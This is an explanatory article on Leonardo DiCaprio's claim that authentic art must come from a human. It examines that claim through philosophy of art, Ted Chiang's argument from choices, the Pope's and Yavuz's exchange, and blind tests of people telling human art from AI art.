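# Leonardo DiCaprio's claim that AI cannot make authentic art

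## What DiCaprio said about AI and art

In December 2025 the American actor Leonardo DiCaprio told Time magazine that artificial intelligence could help young film-makers, but that anything people are going to regard as authentic art has to come from a human being. He was 51, had been a film star for three decades, and was promoting *One Battle After Another*, directed by Paul Thomas Anderson. His quoted remarks on AI run to about 130 words. News outlets in several countries repeated them, often in stronger terms than he had used. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers were already debating whether a work of art needs a human creator.

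His examples concern generative AI, which is software trained on existing works to produce new text, images, sound or video on request. Developers train a program by running it on an enormous number of examples and gradually adjusting it to improve its predictions about them. A text system writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. For many image and video systems, developers add random speckle to pictures and train the program to remove it. The trained program can then start from speckle alone and turn it, step by step, into a new picture.

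The user steers this with a prompt, an instruction usually written in words, such as "a lighthouse in a storm, seen from the sea, at dusk". A prompt can also include a photograph or a recording. DeKraker's *Is Leonardo DiCaprio on Board With AI in Filmmaking?* quotes the director James Cameron on systems that can make up a whole performance "with a text prompt". One user might type a line and keep whatever comes back, while another spends weeks rewriting prompts, throws out nearly everything, and cuts the rest into footage shot with a camera. Both have "used AI", so the meaning of DiCaprio's remark depends on which of them one has in mind.

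### The Time interview

Time named DiCaprio its Entertainer of the Year on 8 December 2025. According to TMZ's *Leonardo DiCaprio Announced as TIME's 2025 Entertainer of the Year* (2025), he told the magazine that he took the part in Anderson's film because it was an original idea, the sort that tends to make studios nervous. Time's profile, *Entertainer of the Year* (2025), by its film critic Stephanie Zacharek with Simmone Shah, came out the same day. It deals mostly with his long career and his environmental work, and AI is a small part of it.

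The print version, Time's *Leonardo DiCaprio* (2025), is dated 29 December and opens with him at fifteen in front of a pile of rented videotapes, awed by James Dean in *East of Eden*. He was struck by how exposed Dean let himself be, and he still admires performances that lack "that hardened shell". This helps a little in interpreting the AI passage, where he relies on the word "humanity" without defining it.

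TheWrap's *Leonardo DiCaprio Says AI Art Can Be 'Brilliant' but Fleeting* quotes that passage most fully. DiCaprio said AI could be an "enhancement tool" for a young film-maker who wants to do something nobody has seen before, but that anything people will authentically think of as art "has to come from the human being". He gave the example of song mashups that are "just absolutely brilliant", such as Michael Jackson doing a song by the Weeknd, or "Bonita Applebum", by the hip-hop group A Tribe Called Quest, in something like the voice of the soul singer Al Green. He said you hear such a song and think "Cool", but then it has its fifteen minutes of fame and disappears among the "other internet junk" because nothing anchors it. "There's no humanity to it," he said, though he again called it brilliant.

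DiCaprio called these songs mashups. TheWrap called them AI-generated covers, which fits the examples better. An AI cover is a version of an existing song in which generative AI has produced the voice or style, often by putting one singer's voice over another's performance. DiCaprio used the word "brilliant" about them three times. He accepts that they impress at first and objects to what happens afterwards.

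He then turned to cinema in general and wondered what would shock audiences next, given how much directors have already tried. He didn't suggest that AI would supply it.

Zacharek also wrote that DiCaprio mourns the fact that "talented and experienced people could lose their jobs" because of AI, and The Daily Star's *Leonardo DiCaprio says AI lacks 'soul', insists it can't create real art* repeated the line. She does not specify which occupations or how many people. Readers have only her paraphrase of this remark, so it would be a mistake to quote the words as DiCaprio's.

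### The remarks of January 2026

Air Mail's *The Last Movie Star* carries at length a new interview that Jonathan Dean did with DiCaprio and Anderson for The Sunday Times in London. It includes the lines that other outlets quoted, but doesn't mention AI. Stenzel (2026) reported on the interview for Entertainment Weekly on 3 January 2026, and other outlets followed. Anyone who came across DiCaprio's comments on AI that month could easily have thought he had returned to the subject in the new interview.

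In that conversation, DiCaprio worried about where people watch films. He said documentaries had disappeared from cinemas and dramas got only a short run while viewers waited for the streaming release, and he wondered whether cinemas would become "silos — like jazz bars". Netflix was then bidding for Warner Bros, the studio behind *One Battle After Another*, and he and Anderson both feared that no one would pay for such an original film on that scale again. Dean's figures help explain the fear, since the film had taken $204.7 million and needed an estimated $300 million to break even. The conversation comes closest to AI when Dean uses the word "slop", now a common term for careless AI output, to describe true-crime programmes.

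In January 2026, press coverage combined the two interviews, repeating DiCaprio's remarks about AI from December 2025. The Express Tribune's *Leonardo DiCaprio questions future of cinemas as audiences shift viewing habits* (2026), published in Pakistan on 4 January, and Complex's *Leonardo DiCaprio Questions the Future of Movie Theaters* both gave his remarks about cinemas, followed by those about AI. Both credited the AI remarks to a separate interview with Time, but a hurried reader could miss that.

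DiCaprio made one other statement that weekend, in a video accepting an acting award from the Palm Springs International Film Festival in California. Flight cancellations linked to the conflict in Venezuela had kept him from attending. The ceremony was on Saturday 3 January, the date the festival had set in an announcement that Celluloid Junkie ran as *Palm Springs International Film Awards to Honor Leonardo DiCaprio* (2025). The photo captions in the Associated Press' *Leonardo DiCaprio on the importance of creating cinema over content* (2026) give the same date, although the article's text places the ceremony on Friday night.

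In the video, quoted in Euronews's *Leonardo DiCaprio on the importance of creating cinema over content* (Mouriquand, 2026), DiCaprio said that original films had become harder to make and protect. He said that what still mattered was "not content, but cinema", and then spoke of "Stories made by people" for an audience that shares them in a dark room. He was contrasting cinema with "content", and the rest of the message is about watching films in company, though he may also have had AI in mind when he said "made by people". The message is consistent with what he told Time and adds very little to it.

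### "Has to come from the human being" and "AI can't be art"

Almost from the start, headlines attributed a stronger claim to DiCaprio than he made in the interview. Film News ran the full quotation under the title *Leonardo DiCaprio argues AI can't be art*, but the quotation contains no such statement. On 9 December, *Leonardo DiCaprio takes a stand against Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on the Greek site Proto Thema, put "It is not a form of art" in quotation marks, as if he had said it. News Arena India published *AI can't be art* (2025) two days later, and by 30 December the claim had become "AI can never be true art" in the summary under The Express Tribune's *Leonardo DiCaprio dismisses AI creations as internet junk with no meaning* (2025).

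The Daily Star's headline put "soul" in quotation marks as the thing DiCaprio finds missing in AI. In the passage itself, he uses the word once, to describe how Al Green sings. Far Out's *Leonardo DiCaprio claims AI "could be an enhancement tool"* drew on the same remarks but led with the encouraging part.

DiCaprio said that for people to think of something as art, it has to come from a human being. "AI can't be art" is a different claim, because it rules out a technology. It follows from his condition only if we also assume that whatever a person makes with AI doesn't come from that person. DiCaprio gave no sign of believing this. He had just imagined a young film-maker using AI to do something new, and he presumably thought the result could be a film in the full sense.

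Suppose a director writes a script, films her actors, and uses an AI system to generate the storm behind them. By DiCaprio's sentence, her film can be art because it comes from her. By the slogan, at least the storm is not art, and on a strict reading the whole film may not be either. If someone instead types one line and posts the clip that comes back, the clip is not art by the slogan. Whether it can be art by DiCaprio's sentence is unclear, because he never said how much has to come from the person, or which parts.

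DiCaprio's own example complicates his claim, because in a plain sense the cover does come from quite a few human beings. People wrote the Weeknd's song, Michael Jackson's singing made his voice recognisable, and somebody thought of putting the two together and liked the result enough to post it. If DiCaprio still finds no humanity in it, he must want more than human involvement, possibly a person who means the thing and has put something of themselves into it. Film News quotes him saying in the same interview that you should appear in public only "when you have something to say". He was talking about publicity, so this is a guess, but that remark may be the closest he comes to explaining what the covers lack.

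### Four separate claims

The passage in Time, with Zacharek's paraphrase, holds four claims that could each be true or false without the others:

1. AI can be a useful tool for film-makers.
2. Art needs a human source.
3. AI works do not last, because they lack humanity.
4. Skilled people may lose work to AI.

The claim about tools is the mildest, though DiCaprio's version of it is bolder than it looks. He spoke of doing something "we've never seen before", which is a prediction about novelty. Software that only made familiar shots cheaper would be useful without bearing him out. (The Express Tribune's December story has him recommending AI to young film-makers with limited resources. Money doesn't come into the sentence that TheWrap quotes.)

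DiCaprio's claim that art needs a human source could be about what art is or about what people will accept as art. His wording doesn't settle which, because "thought of as art" sounds like a point about audiences, while "has to come from" sounds more like a definition. Surveys can help show how listeners react when they learn that the singer never sang the song, which a definition can't predict, but they can't settle what art is.

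DiCaprio observes that AI covers fade quickly and attributes this to their lack of humanity. Someone could test the observation by comparing listening figures for AI covers and human covers, since plenty of human-made music also fades quickly. The explanation is much harder to test, because a cover might fade for lack of humanity or simply because it is a joke that works once. DiCaprio offers the fading as support for his rule about art, but it is not very strong support. If AI songs lasted for decades, he could still hold that they aren't art. People have also forgotten a great deal of human art, so staying power can't be what makes something art.

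The claim about jobs doesn't depend on the others. A studio that wants a passable crowd scene may stop hiring the people who used to make one, whether or not the result is art and whether or not audiences feel that anything is missing. This worry is also in some tension with DiCaprio's hope for young people. If AI lets a newcomer make an ambitious film without a crew, the people who would have been in that crew are among the "talented and experienced" people Zacharek mentions.

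## Philosophical arguments on whether art needs a human maker

DiCaprio gave Time a conclusion and a couple of examples, with hardly any of the reasoning that would connect them. Going by his complaint that the covers have "no humanity", the argument may run something like this:

1. A thing is art only if it expresses something its maker felt or meant.
2. Generative AI systems don't feel or mean anything.
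3. The maker of an AI cover is the system, and not the person who typed the prompt.
4. So AI covers aren't art.

The fourth step follows from the first three. Philosophers have argued over step 1 for more than a century, mostly without computers in mind. Step 2 is a claim about machines. Step 3 is about who did the work, so it could be true of one cover and false of another.

The soul version of "Bonita Applebum" is a good test case because people supplied so much of it. In A Tribe Called Quest's 1990 original, the rapper Q-Tip tries to charm a woman over a backing that the group built from older records, including "Daylight" by the 1970s soul group RAMP. The soul version's singing style comes from Al Green's records, and somebody had the idea of combining that style with the song. The software still has a lot to add, since a rap has very little tune to keep and a soul song needs one.

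DiCaprio didn't say who made the version he had in mind, or how. Suppose there are three versions. Ana types "Bonita Applebum as a slow 1970s soul song" and posts the first result. Ben spends a month on his, generating hundreds of takes, rewriting his prompts and splicing the best parts together. The third comes from a bot that its owner started long ago and that now picks old hits and posts soul versions of them with nobody listening.

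### Tolstoy and Collingwood on expressing a feeling

Step 1 is close to the view of the Russian novelist Leo Tolstoy. In *What Is Art?* (1898) he defined art as an activity in which one person deliberately uses outward signs, such as words, sounds or movements, to pass on feelings he has lived through, so that other people feel them too. In Tolstoy's example, a boy who has met a wolf makes art if he tells the story so that his listeners feel the fear he felt. The story is still art if he invented the wolf, provided he has been afraid of wolves and wants his listeners to feel that fear.

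The bot fails this test because it has lived through nothing. But Tolstoy also held that the one sure sign of real art is its power to infect people with feeling, and the bot's song might well make someone cry. Tolstoy assumed that a feeling in the audience must have begun in the artist, so he never had to choose between his definition and this sign. The bot's song could show the sign without meeting the definition. The definition probably matters more, because Tolstoy thought the point of art was to join the listener to another person, and the only people this song could join the listener to are Q-Tip and Al Green, who had no part in sending it.

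Ana has a stronger case under Tolstoy's definition of art than one might expect, because he included lullabies, jokes and mimicry. If she laughed with pleasure at the thought of Al Green singing this lyric, and posted the result so that others would laugh too, she is roughly in the position of someone doing an impression at a party. But Tolstoy also warned against counterfeit art. One way to make it was borrowing, in which the artist reuses material from admired works and the audience mistakes its memory of those works for a new feeling. DiCaprio's objection to these songs is very similar, though Tolstoy's would also apply to many covers by human singers.

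R. G. Collingwood, an English philosopher, agreed in *The Principles of Art* (1938) that art expresses feeling, but he thought the artist doesn't know at the start what the feeling is. The artist is aware only that he feels something, and he finds out what it is by working on the poem or the tune. A craftsman, by contrast, knows what he wants to make before he begins. A joiner, for example, has the measurements of a table before he chooses how to build it.

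By that standard Ana has placed an order, and the software has filled it. Ben may have started in the same way. But suppose that on the thirtieth take he finds the voice too confident, and realises he has always heard the lyric as a man talking to keep his nerve up. He keeps asking for less confidence until he can hear that man. This is very nearly what Collingwood meant by expression, even though Ben hasn't sung a note. Someone could object that Ben only recognised an expression the software had produced by chance. Collingwood thought a painter comes to see the subject by handling the paint, and Ben does very little direct work with the sound.

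Collingwood used the word "amusement" for work that arouses a feeling purely for people to enjoy, so that the feeling is used up in the experience and doesn't carry over into the rest of their lives. The reaction DiCaprio describes, a "Cool" followed by nothing, fits this description well. But Collingwood also considered much of the film business amusement. He thought the cinema, the gramophone and the radio were well suited to amusement and propaganda and poorly suited to art, because the audience could only receive and not take part. The borrowing in an AI cover would not have bothered him, since he urged artists to take whatever they could use from one another and to vow never to sue over copyright.

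### Danto and Dickie on the art world

Expression theories have trouble with the many twentieth-century artworks that don't seem to express much. In 1964 Andy Warhol exhibited plywood boxes that looked almost exactly like the cartons used to ship Brillo soap pads to supermarkets. The American philosopher Arthur Danto asked why the boxes were art and the cartons weren't, given that nobody could tell by looking. He argued in his article "The Artworld" that the difference lay in the surrounding theory and history of art, which allowed people to see Warhol's box as a contribution to sculpture.

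In *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace* (1981), Danto added that a work of art is about something and embodies what it is about. He imagined a row of identical red canvases. One shows the Red Sea after the Israelites have crossed and the Egyptians have drowned, another is a Moscow landscape titled "Red Square", and another is just a thing that somebody painted red.

Suppose the three covers sound exactly alike. The bot's cover isn't about anything, so it resembles the plain red thing. But Ben might release his to make the point that hip-hop producers built songs like this one out of soul records, and that his cover turns the song back into soul. His recording would then be about that history and let people hear it. For Danto, that could be enough to make it art, whatever Ben felt. The month of work isn't essential either, because Ana could make the same point with her one line.

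In 1974 George Dickie, another American philosopher, proposed that a work of art is an artefact that somebody, acting on behalf of the art world, has put forward as a candidate for appreciation. An artist alone in a studio can do this. Philosophers often study his theory and Danto's together, as Lemkow (2011) does in *Institutional Definitions of Art*, though Danto didn't accept Dickie's version.

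Dickie considered the case of Betsy, a chimpanzee at the Baltimore zoo whose paintings were shown at the Field Museum, a natural history museum in Chicago. He argued that they weren't art there but would have been if the city's Art Institute had exhibited them. Even then, they would have been the art of whoever exhibited them, because Betsy couldn't think of herself as a member of the art world. By the same reasoning, the bot's songs are not art while they go unheard, but a curator who picked one and played it in a gallery could make it art, and would be the artist.

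AI covers therefore easily qualify as art under Dickie's theory. Ana's becomes art as soon as she offers it to people for appreciation. But Dickie was only separating art from non-art, and he allowed for bad art, so DiCaprio could accept the theory and still call her song junk.

Even this theory requires a person. Tolstoy says the artist must have felt something, and Collingwood says the artist must find out what he feels. Danto requires someone who means something by the work, and Dickie requires someone to present it. If "has to come from the human being" requires only that a person did something essential, all four agree with DiCaprio. They disagree about what the person has to do, and DiCaprio didn't tell Time his view on that.

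None of these definitions is likely to win general acceptance. Hudson-Miles and Broadey note in *What is a Work of Art?* that Dickie's 1974 essay begins by surveying earlier attempts to state necessary and sufficient conditions for art, meaning features that all art has and nothing else has. They call the search endless and "perhaps hopeless".

### What "authentically" could mean

DiCaprio was talking about what will be "authentically thought of as art", not simply saying that art has to come from a human being, and the meaning of "authentically" is unclear. In *Authenticity in Art*, the philosopher Denis Dutton (2003) recommended asking of any such phrase, "Authentic as opposed to what?" The Dutch forger Han van Meegeren passed off his own paintings as Vermeers. Each is a fake Vermeer but also, as Dutton pointed out, an authentic van Meegeren.

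Dutton distinguished two kinds of authenticity. A work has nominal authenticity when people have correctly identified its origins, such as who made it and when. It has expressive authenticity when it truly expresses the values and beliefs of a person or a society. Van Meegeren's paintings lacked nominal authenticity while they were attributed to Vermeer. A greeting-card verse credited to its actual author can have nominal authenticity but very little expressive authenticity.

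An AI cover can easily be nominally authentic. Ana's post is accurate if it says "AI soul version of Bonita Applebum", but if she presents the track as a lost Al Green session from 1972, it's a fake like the forged Vermeers. DiCaprio wasn't complaining about that kind of fakery, since he knew what he was hearing and never suggested that anyone had tried to fool him.

HandWiki's *Authenticity in Art* (2022) extends nominal authenticity to performances, where it depends on how closely the performers follow the composer's or playwright's intentions. The soul version differs greatly from what A Tribe Called Quest recorded, but so does any bold cover by a human band. People don't think less of a cover for being different, so the difference can't be the fault DiCaprio finds in the soul version either.

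His remark about humanity and his liking for performances without a "hardened shell" both suggest that he means expressive authenticity. On this reading, he is saying that a work has to be a true expression of someone, which repeats step 1 of the argument. If he was only predicting what audiences will accept, "authentically" means little more than "really", and what people believe about the maker may well affect what they accept.

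The word has more senses than Dutton's two. *Authenticity in aesthetics* (Windsor and García-Carril Puy, 2026) defines a thing as authentic if it truly has some relevant feature that people claim for it. The paper divides these features into four groups, which concern an object's material, the work's identity, its culture and the person behind it. DiCaprio probably had the last of these in mind, but an Al Green impression also raises the cultural question. Green's style came out of gospel and the Black churches of the American South, and a listener could object to software imitating it whether or not Ana meant what she posted.

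### Ted Chiang's argument from choices

Tolstoy and Collingwood can explain why the bot isn't an artist, but they are less help with step 3, which says that Ana isn't one either. The American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang supplies an argument for that step in his New Yorker essay *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), which proposes that art results from making a great many choices. A writer chooses nearly every word, so a story of ten thousand words takes something like ten thousand choices. A prompt of a hundred words takes about a hundred, and the software has to make the rest.

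Chiang argued that it can do that by averaging what other writers have done, which gives bland prose, or by imitating one writer, which gives derivative prose. He applied the same reasoning to pictures, arguing that someone who asks for a knight fighting a dragon may get an exquisite image but can't take credit for the exquisite parts.

He also rejected the idea that a person can supply the inspiration and leave the labour to a machine, because he thought the small choices an artist makes while carrying out the work matter as much as the big ones made at the start. For example, if every sentence in a thriller were replaced with another that meant the same thing, the book would probably be less exciting, even with the same plot.

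The essay's second argument supports step 2. Language requires an intention to communicate, and in Chiang's view ChatGPT has none. It can produce the words "I'm happy to see you" without being happy to see anybody, whereas a dog can show that it's happy to see you without using words. This also explains why art needn't be original to matter. Millions of people have said "I'm sorry", but it still means something when someone says it sincerely.

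Ana's prompt has eight words, so by Chiang's count she made about eight choices. Her song contains thousands, but Q-Tip chose the words, Al Green and his musicians worked out the style, and the software settled everything else. A human soul singer would also have kept the words, but would have decided how to phrase each one and when to hold back or let go. Ana made none of those decisions, which are a large part of what people value in Green's singing.

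Yet Ana can still mean something by the song. Suppose she sends it to an old friend because they both wore out the two records in the same summer. The song would then be like the shop-bought greeting cards Chiang discusses, which people send sincerely although everyone knows they didn't write the verse. The message would be hers, but she could hardly claim to have written the music.

In 2024 Chiang called the fiction written by language models terrible. That remark has dated, but better output doesn't weaken his main argument, because the person typing the prompt has made no more choices than before. A longer prompt does let the user make more choices, but Chiang thought that even four thousand characters, the limit on the image generator he discussed, were too few to describe every detail of a scene. He took his argument further in a March 2025 lecture at Princeton, which the Center for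 Digital Humanities described in *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025). The lecture had the same title, so he evidently hadn't softened his position.

Matteo Wong (2024) replied within the week in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*. He thought artists had every right to be angry at companies whose programs he described as built on stolen work, but that the artists' arguments didn't always make sense. He considered AI art real, though not revolutionary.

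### Photographs, found objects and long sessions

Defenders of AI art most often compare it to photography. In 1859 the French poet Charles Baudelaire called photography the refuge of failed painters and said its proper place was as a servant to the sciences and the arts, which is close to calling AI an "enhancement tool". A camera records every leaf on a tree without the photographer choosing any of them, yet hardly anyone now denies that photographs can be art.

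Chiang anticipated this reply. He thought people misjudged photography because they couldn't yet see how many choices it offered, which became obvious once photographers had learned to make them. He doubted that a text prompt offers as many. The history of photography doesn't settle the matter, but it does show that a machine can produce all the detail in a picture and still leave room for an artist, and that people are bad at judging how much room there is in the early years of a technology. Photography also differs in that the leaves in a photograph were on a real tree, while an image generator works out its leaves from other people's pictures.

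Found objects raise more problems for Chiang's view. In 1917 the French artist Marcel Duchamp bought a urinal, signed it "R. Mutt", titled it *Fountain* and sent it to an exhibition in New York. He made perhaps half a dozen choices. If *Fountain* is art, as most art historians believe, then art doesn't need thousands of choices. Chiang could answer that he had offered only a generalisation. Dutton's later book, *The Art Instinct*, gives that answer some support by listing twelve features typical of art. Valentine explains that Dutton thought philosophers were wrong to concentrate on odd cases like Duchamp's instead of starting from standard ones.

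Dutton's list of features includes pleasure, skill, style, novelty and the expression of an individual personality, but he didn't require a work to have all of them. Ana's cover gives pleasure and has a definite style, but shows little of her skill and hardly any of her personality. On this approach it is a marginal case, more so than Ben's.

In *Appropriation and Authorship in Contemporary Art*, Sherri Irvin (2005) asked why we consider appropriation artists, but not forgers, to be authors. Appropriation artists follow Duchamp in taking over existing works, sometimes with barely a change, while forgers may put in a lot more effort. Irvin answered that artists are ultimately responsible for whatever aims they pursue in their work, while the nature of forgery fixes the forger's main aim in advance. On this view, Ana would be the author of her cover if she decided what it was for. If she only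 wanted something that would pass as Al Green, her position would be closer to the forger's.

Chiang partly accepted the argument that a person can make art with AI through long sessions of selecting and revising. The film director Bennett Miller exhibited pictures at the Gagosian gallery that he had made with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. He wrote detailed prompts, had the program revise the results repeatedly, and went through more than a hundred thousand images to arrive at twenty. Chiang agreed that someone with such fine control deserves to be called an artist. But he thought Miller had made the software do something its makers never intended, and that companies would rather sell a product that takes little effort. This prediction about the market doesn't settle what a person can do with the tools.

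Miller's case also shows how hard it is to count choices. Information theory measures them in bits, with one bit for a choice between two equally likely options. Picking 20 pictures from a finished pile of 100,000 comes to about 270 bits. Claude Shannon, who founded the theory, estimated that English prose carries roughly one bit per letter, so 270 bits is equivalent to only about fifty words. But Miller also developed images as he went. If he looked at four at a time and kept one to develop, each round was worth two bits, and 25,000 rounds would come to 50,000 bits. That is about nine thousand words, nearly as many as in Chiang's short story. Miller's true figure is presumably somewhere in between, and the calculation suggests that revising adds far more than picking does. This favours Ben, who spent his month redirecting the song. He would have contributed much less if he had generated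 a thousand versions and chosen one.

Boucher, a writer and painter who also works with AI, disputes Chiang's count of ten thousand choices because it doesn't match his own experience. When he makes a picture with AI, he has to think about the people in it, their expressions, the weather, the viewpoint and the lens. But when he is writing or painting well, it feels almost as if he has switched off his ability to choose. Chiang had allowed for unconscious choices, so Boucher's experience doesn't refute him. But the number is very hard to check, because nobody can say how many unconscious choices went into a paragraph.

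### Hertzmann and Coeckelbergh on machine artists

Like DiCaprio, Aaron Hertzmann, a computer scientist at Adobe Research, concluded that AI cannot make art, but he held that people can make art with it. Hertzmann (2018), in *Can Computers Create Art?*, surveyed technologies that had automated parts of art, including photography and animation. Each time, people first reacted with fear and denial, and artists then found new kinds of work. He argued that art is made by social agents as a kind of exchange, comparable to giving presents or telling stories, and depends on people who can have relationships and care what others think of them. Because a computer can't take part in that exchange, he considered it a tool like the camera and gave the credit to the person using it.

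Hertzmann thus accepts art made with machines but rejects the idea that machines can be artists. On his view, Ana and Ben are both artists because both have used a tool to make something for other people, though Ana's contribution may be trivial. He would presumably credit the bot's songs to whoever set it running. Neither Chiang nor Hertzmann would call the software an artist, but Hertzmann asks only whether someone in the exchange is a person, while Chiang also considers how much that person decided.

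Hertzmann allowed that this could change, since software might one day become a social agent or people might start treating it as one. In Le Random's interview *Aaron Hertzmann on Caring About People*, Peter Bauman asked him whether AI agents that deal with each other and with people were already bringing about this change. Hertzmann said that he wasn't merely making a normative statement about how people ought to treat machines. He also warned against concluding that all of art can be automated because many artistic tasks can be.

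Hertzmann (2023), in a talk also titled *Can Computers Create Art?*, added that AI would not have human-level intelligence in the foreseeable future. That prediction looks much less safe now, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because a system could be better than everyone at mathematics and still have no friends and no reputation to lose. The weaker point is the concept of a "social agent". Many people already confide in chatbots and grow fond of them. If an agent's social standing depends on how others treat it, a shift in public opinion might make a machine an artist without any change in the machine.

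The Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh is more open to the idea of machine artists. In *Can Machines Create Art?* (2017) he divided the question into what creating is, what art is, and what we mean when we say that a machine creates it. He found the usual criteria unstable and argued that philosophers should consider non-human forms of creativity, along with work that people and machines do together. He also questioned whether machines should have to meet criteria set in advance. People might come to see a machine as an artist when they encounter its work, before anyone has a theory to justify that view. He didn't claim that any existing machine had reached that status, but he left the possibility open.

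Somebody who hears the bot's "Bonita Applebum" knowing nothing about it might have an encounter of this kind. The obvious objection is that people are easy to fool. Chiang compares chatbots to butterflies whose wing spots frighten birds by resembling a predator's eyes. A listener who feels a presence in the bot's singing may be making the same mistake as the birds. Coeckelbergh can answer that we have no other way of recognising artists, since nobody inspects a singer's feelings directly. His approach also gives some weight to DiCaprio's own experience of these songs, which DiCaprio thought were brilliant before he lost interest.

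### Pope Leo XIV and Sarp Kerem Yavuz

Pope Leo XIV is the best-known recent defender of a position like DiCaprio's. In *To the Artists participating in the Meeting* (2026), an address to artists and curators at the Vatican on 2 October, he argued that art differs from anything a machine calculates from millions of other people's images, and that the difference is "ontological" before it is aesthetic. He said that algorithms lack "the spark of the human".

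An ontological difference is a difference in what kind of thing something is, so the Pope's claim doesn't depend on how good or bad AI pictures look. Danto made a similar point about the Brillo boxes, since he thought that two things could look alike and only one of them be art. But he thought the difference came from theory and history, which a gallery can provide for almost any object, whereas the Pope thought it came from the maker.

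In the address, Leo also recalled Saint Augustine's description of the human heart as restless in its search for truth, and said that art, "when it is authentic", shares this restlessness. This is expressive authenticity in Dutton's sense. Leo contrasted such art with search engines, which he said only return what already exists and tend to give people what they already want.

*Pope Leo builds Church's case that an A.I. output is not art* (Schrader, 2026) traces the October speech to two earlier texts. In a message of 24 January, the Pope warned that AI could turn people into passive consumers of "unthought thoughts" and of anonymous products made without love. He also asked for clear labels on AI-generated content, a demand for nominal authenticity. In May he published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching). In it he stated step 2 of the argument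 as plain fact, writing that AI systems have no body and no experiences, feel neither joy nor pain, and don't understand what they produce.

People who agree on what art is for can still disagree about a particular work. In the encyclical, the Pope lists Beethoven's Ninth Symphony among works of art that have become almost prophetic, and he hears in it a desire for unity. Tolstoy also believed that art should bring people together, but he had judged the Ninth to be bad art because it didn't unite listeners who lacked special training.

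Antonio Spadaro, a priest and an official in the Vatican department that organised the October meeting, wrote in Commonweal that the Pope had gone beyond Hollywood's question of whether a machine can make art to ask what art preserves that a machine will never possess. This fairly describes the encyclical's interest in art, but the Pope's question assumes that a machine cannot make art.

On 27 October, Sarp Kerem Yavuz, a French Turkish artist and curator who writes a column on art and technology, answered a social-media post in which the Pope had repeated his October remarks. In *An open letter to Pope Leo XIV in defence of AI-generated art*, Yavuz (2026) accused the Pope of setting up a false choice between human artists and artists who use AI. He argued that people have always made art with tools, starting with the brush, and that AI is the latest of these. He conceded that AI can produce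 images without purpose or craft. But he said that anybody can also take a blurred, overexposed photograph with a digital camera on autofocus, and that artists decide how far to control their tools.

Yavuz gave two examples from photography. Richard Mosse photographed fighters in eastern Congo on infrared film, which the American military had developed in the 1940s to detect camouflage. The film turns green leaves magenta, so the war appears in a pink landscape. Jon Rafman made a body of work entirely from Google Street View screenshots.

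Mosse's work gives the argument little support, because he chose his subjects, went to Congo and took the pictures himself. The film changed the colours, but he knew it would. Rafman is a much better example, since a car-mounted camera took all his pictures automatically and his work was finding and choosing them. If that is enough for art, the choosing that Miller and Ben did should count as well. Yavuz added that, by the Pope's reasoning, Rafman's pictures might be ontologically lacking too. This doesn't quite follow, because the Pope was objecting to images calculated from other people's images, whereas a Street View camera records a real street.

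The Pope and Yavuz may disagree less than the letter implies. The Pope spoke about what a machine can generate and never mentioned artists who use one. Yavuz was attacking a consequence he had drawn himself, much as the headline writers did with DiCaprio. The Pope's description fits the bot very well, and Yavuz's defence fits Ben. Neither man says how much control an artist needs over the software, so their arguments don't settle Ana's case.

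## Tests in which people are not told who made the work

DiCaprio already knew that AI had made the song covers when he complained that they have no humanity. If he meant that something is audibly missing from them, listeners who don't know this should be able to notice it too. Researchers can check this with a blind test, in which people judge works without knowing whether a human or an AI made them.

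If a researcher plays someone the bot's "Bonita Applebum" and a soul version by a human band, and asks which is the AI, a listener who is guessing will be right half the time, so 50% is the baseline. Luck matters more in short tests. About one guesser in six scores 70% or better on ten works, but only about one in 300 does on fifty. A score far below 50% is also informative, because someone who calls every AI song human and every human song AI scores zero but can clearly hear a difference.

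The researcher could instead ask which version the listener prefers. Preference is a separate measure because people can tell two versions apart without preferring either, and can prefer one without knowing why. Taken as a remark about sound, DiCaprio's complaint is right only if AI covers sound different and the difference is a fault.

### The AI Art Turing Test

In the autumn of 2024, Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to say which of fifty pictures were made by humans and which by AI. More than 11,000 people took part. Alexander called it a Turing test, after the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 judging a machine's intelligence by whether people could tell its answers from a person's.

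Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* used 24 human works and 26 AI pictures. The human works ranged from fifteenth-century panels to recent digital art, and included a Gauguin and a Basquiat. The AI pictures came from people who make AI art, and the selection excluded any with garbled text or misshapen hands. It also avoided the glossy look that most people already associated with image generators. This made the test harder than spotting AI pictures on social media, where nobody has removed the bad ones.

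The median score was 60%. Someone guessing would do that well about one time in ten, but at least half of the respondents did, so as a group they could tell human pictures from AI ones slightly better than chance. They relied heavily on style. They labelled three-quarters of the nineteenth-century-style pictures human and less than a third of the digital ones, though both groups were split nearly evenly between human and AI work. Six in ten took a painting by Ingres for AI, possibly because the temple in it carries the letters "OMHP", which are part of Homer's name in Greek but look like gibberish in English.

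Professional artists did much better, scoring 66%, and five respondents got 49 out of 50, which is practically impossible by luck. A friend of Alexander's who draws under the name Ilzo told him that the details gave away one AI picture of a ruined gateway. The worn paint didn't suggest what the gate had looked like when new, the ornaments resembled nothing in particular, and some of the arches trailed off. She said that human artists leave a detail vague when they don't know what it should be.

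Her explanation is the best evidence from this test that a human maker can leave a visible trace. It also fits Chiang's argument about choices, since she noticed that nobody seemed to have decided what the ornaments were. But better software can remove faults like incoherent detail, and these pictures are two years old.

People also played a part in the AI pictures. A reader named Jack Galler submitted the most popular picture in the test, an AI café scene by a river, because he thought it was good. Alexander then picked it from many submissions. These choices make it more like Ben's cover than the bot's, so someone who sensed a human mind behind the café wasn't completely wrong.

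### Favourites that people took for human work

Alexander also asked people to name their favourite picture, and the two most popular were both made by AI. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed his data to see whether people had believed their favourites were human-made. Of the 9,152 respondents who had named a favourite and judged whether it was human-made, 76.6% said it was. Other respondents judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time.

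That gap could arise because some people say "human" more often than others do, and some pictures look human to nearly everybody. Chen and colleagues controlled for both. For example, if a woman calls pictures human 5 percentage points more often than the average respondent, and 40% of respondents call a particular picture human, we would expect her to call it human about 45% of the time. If it is also her favourite, the figure rises to about 67%. Across all respondents, the increase for a favourite picture averaged 22.1 percentage points, almost exactly the raw gap.

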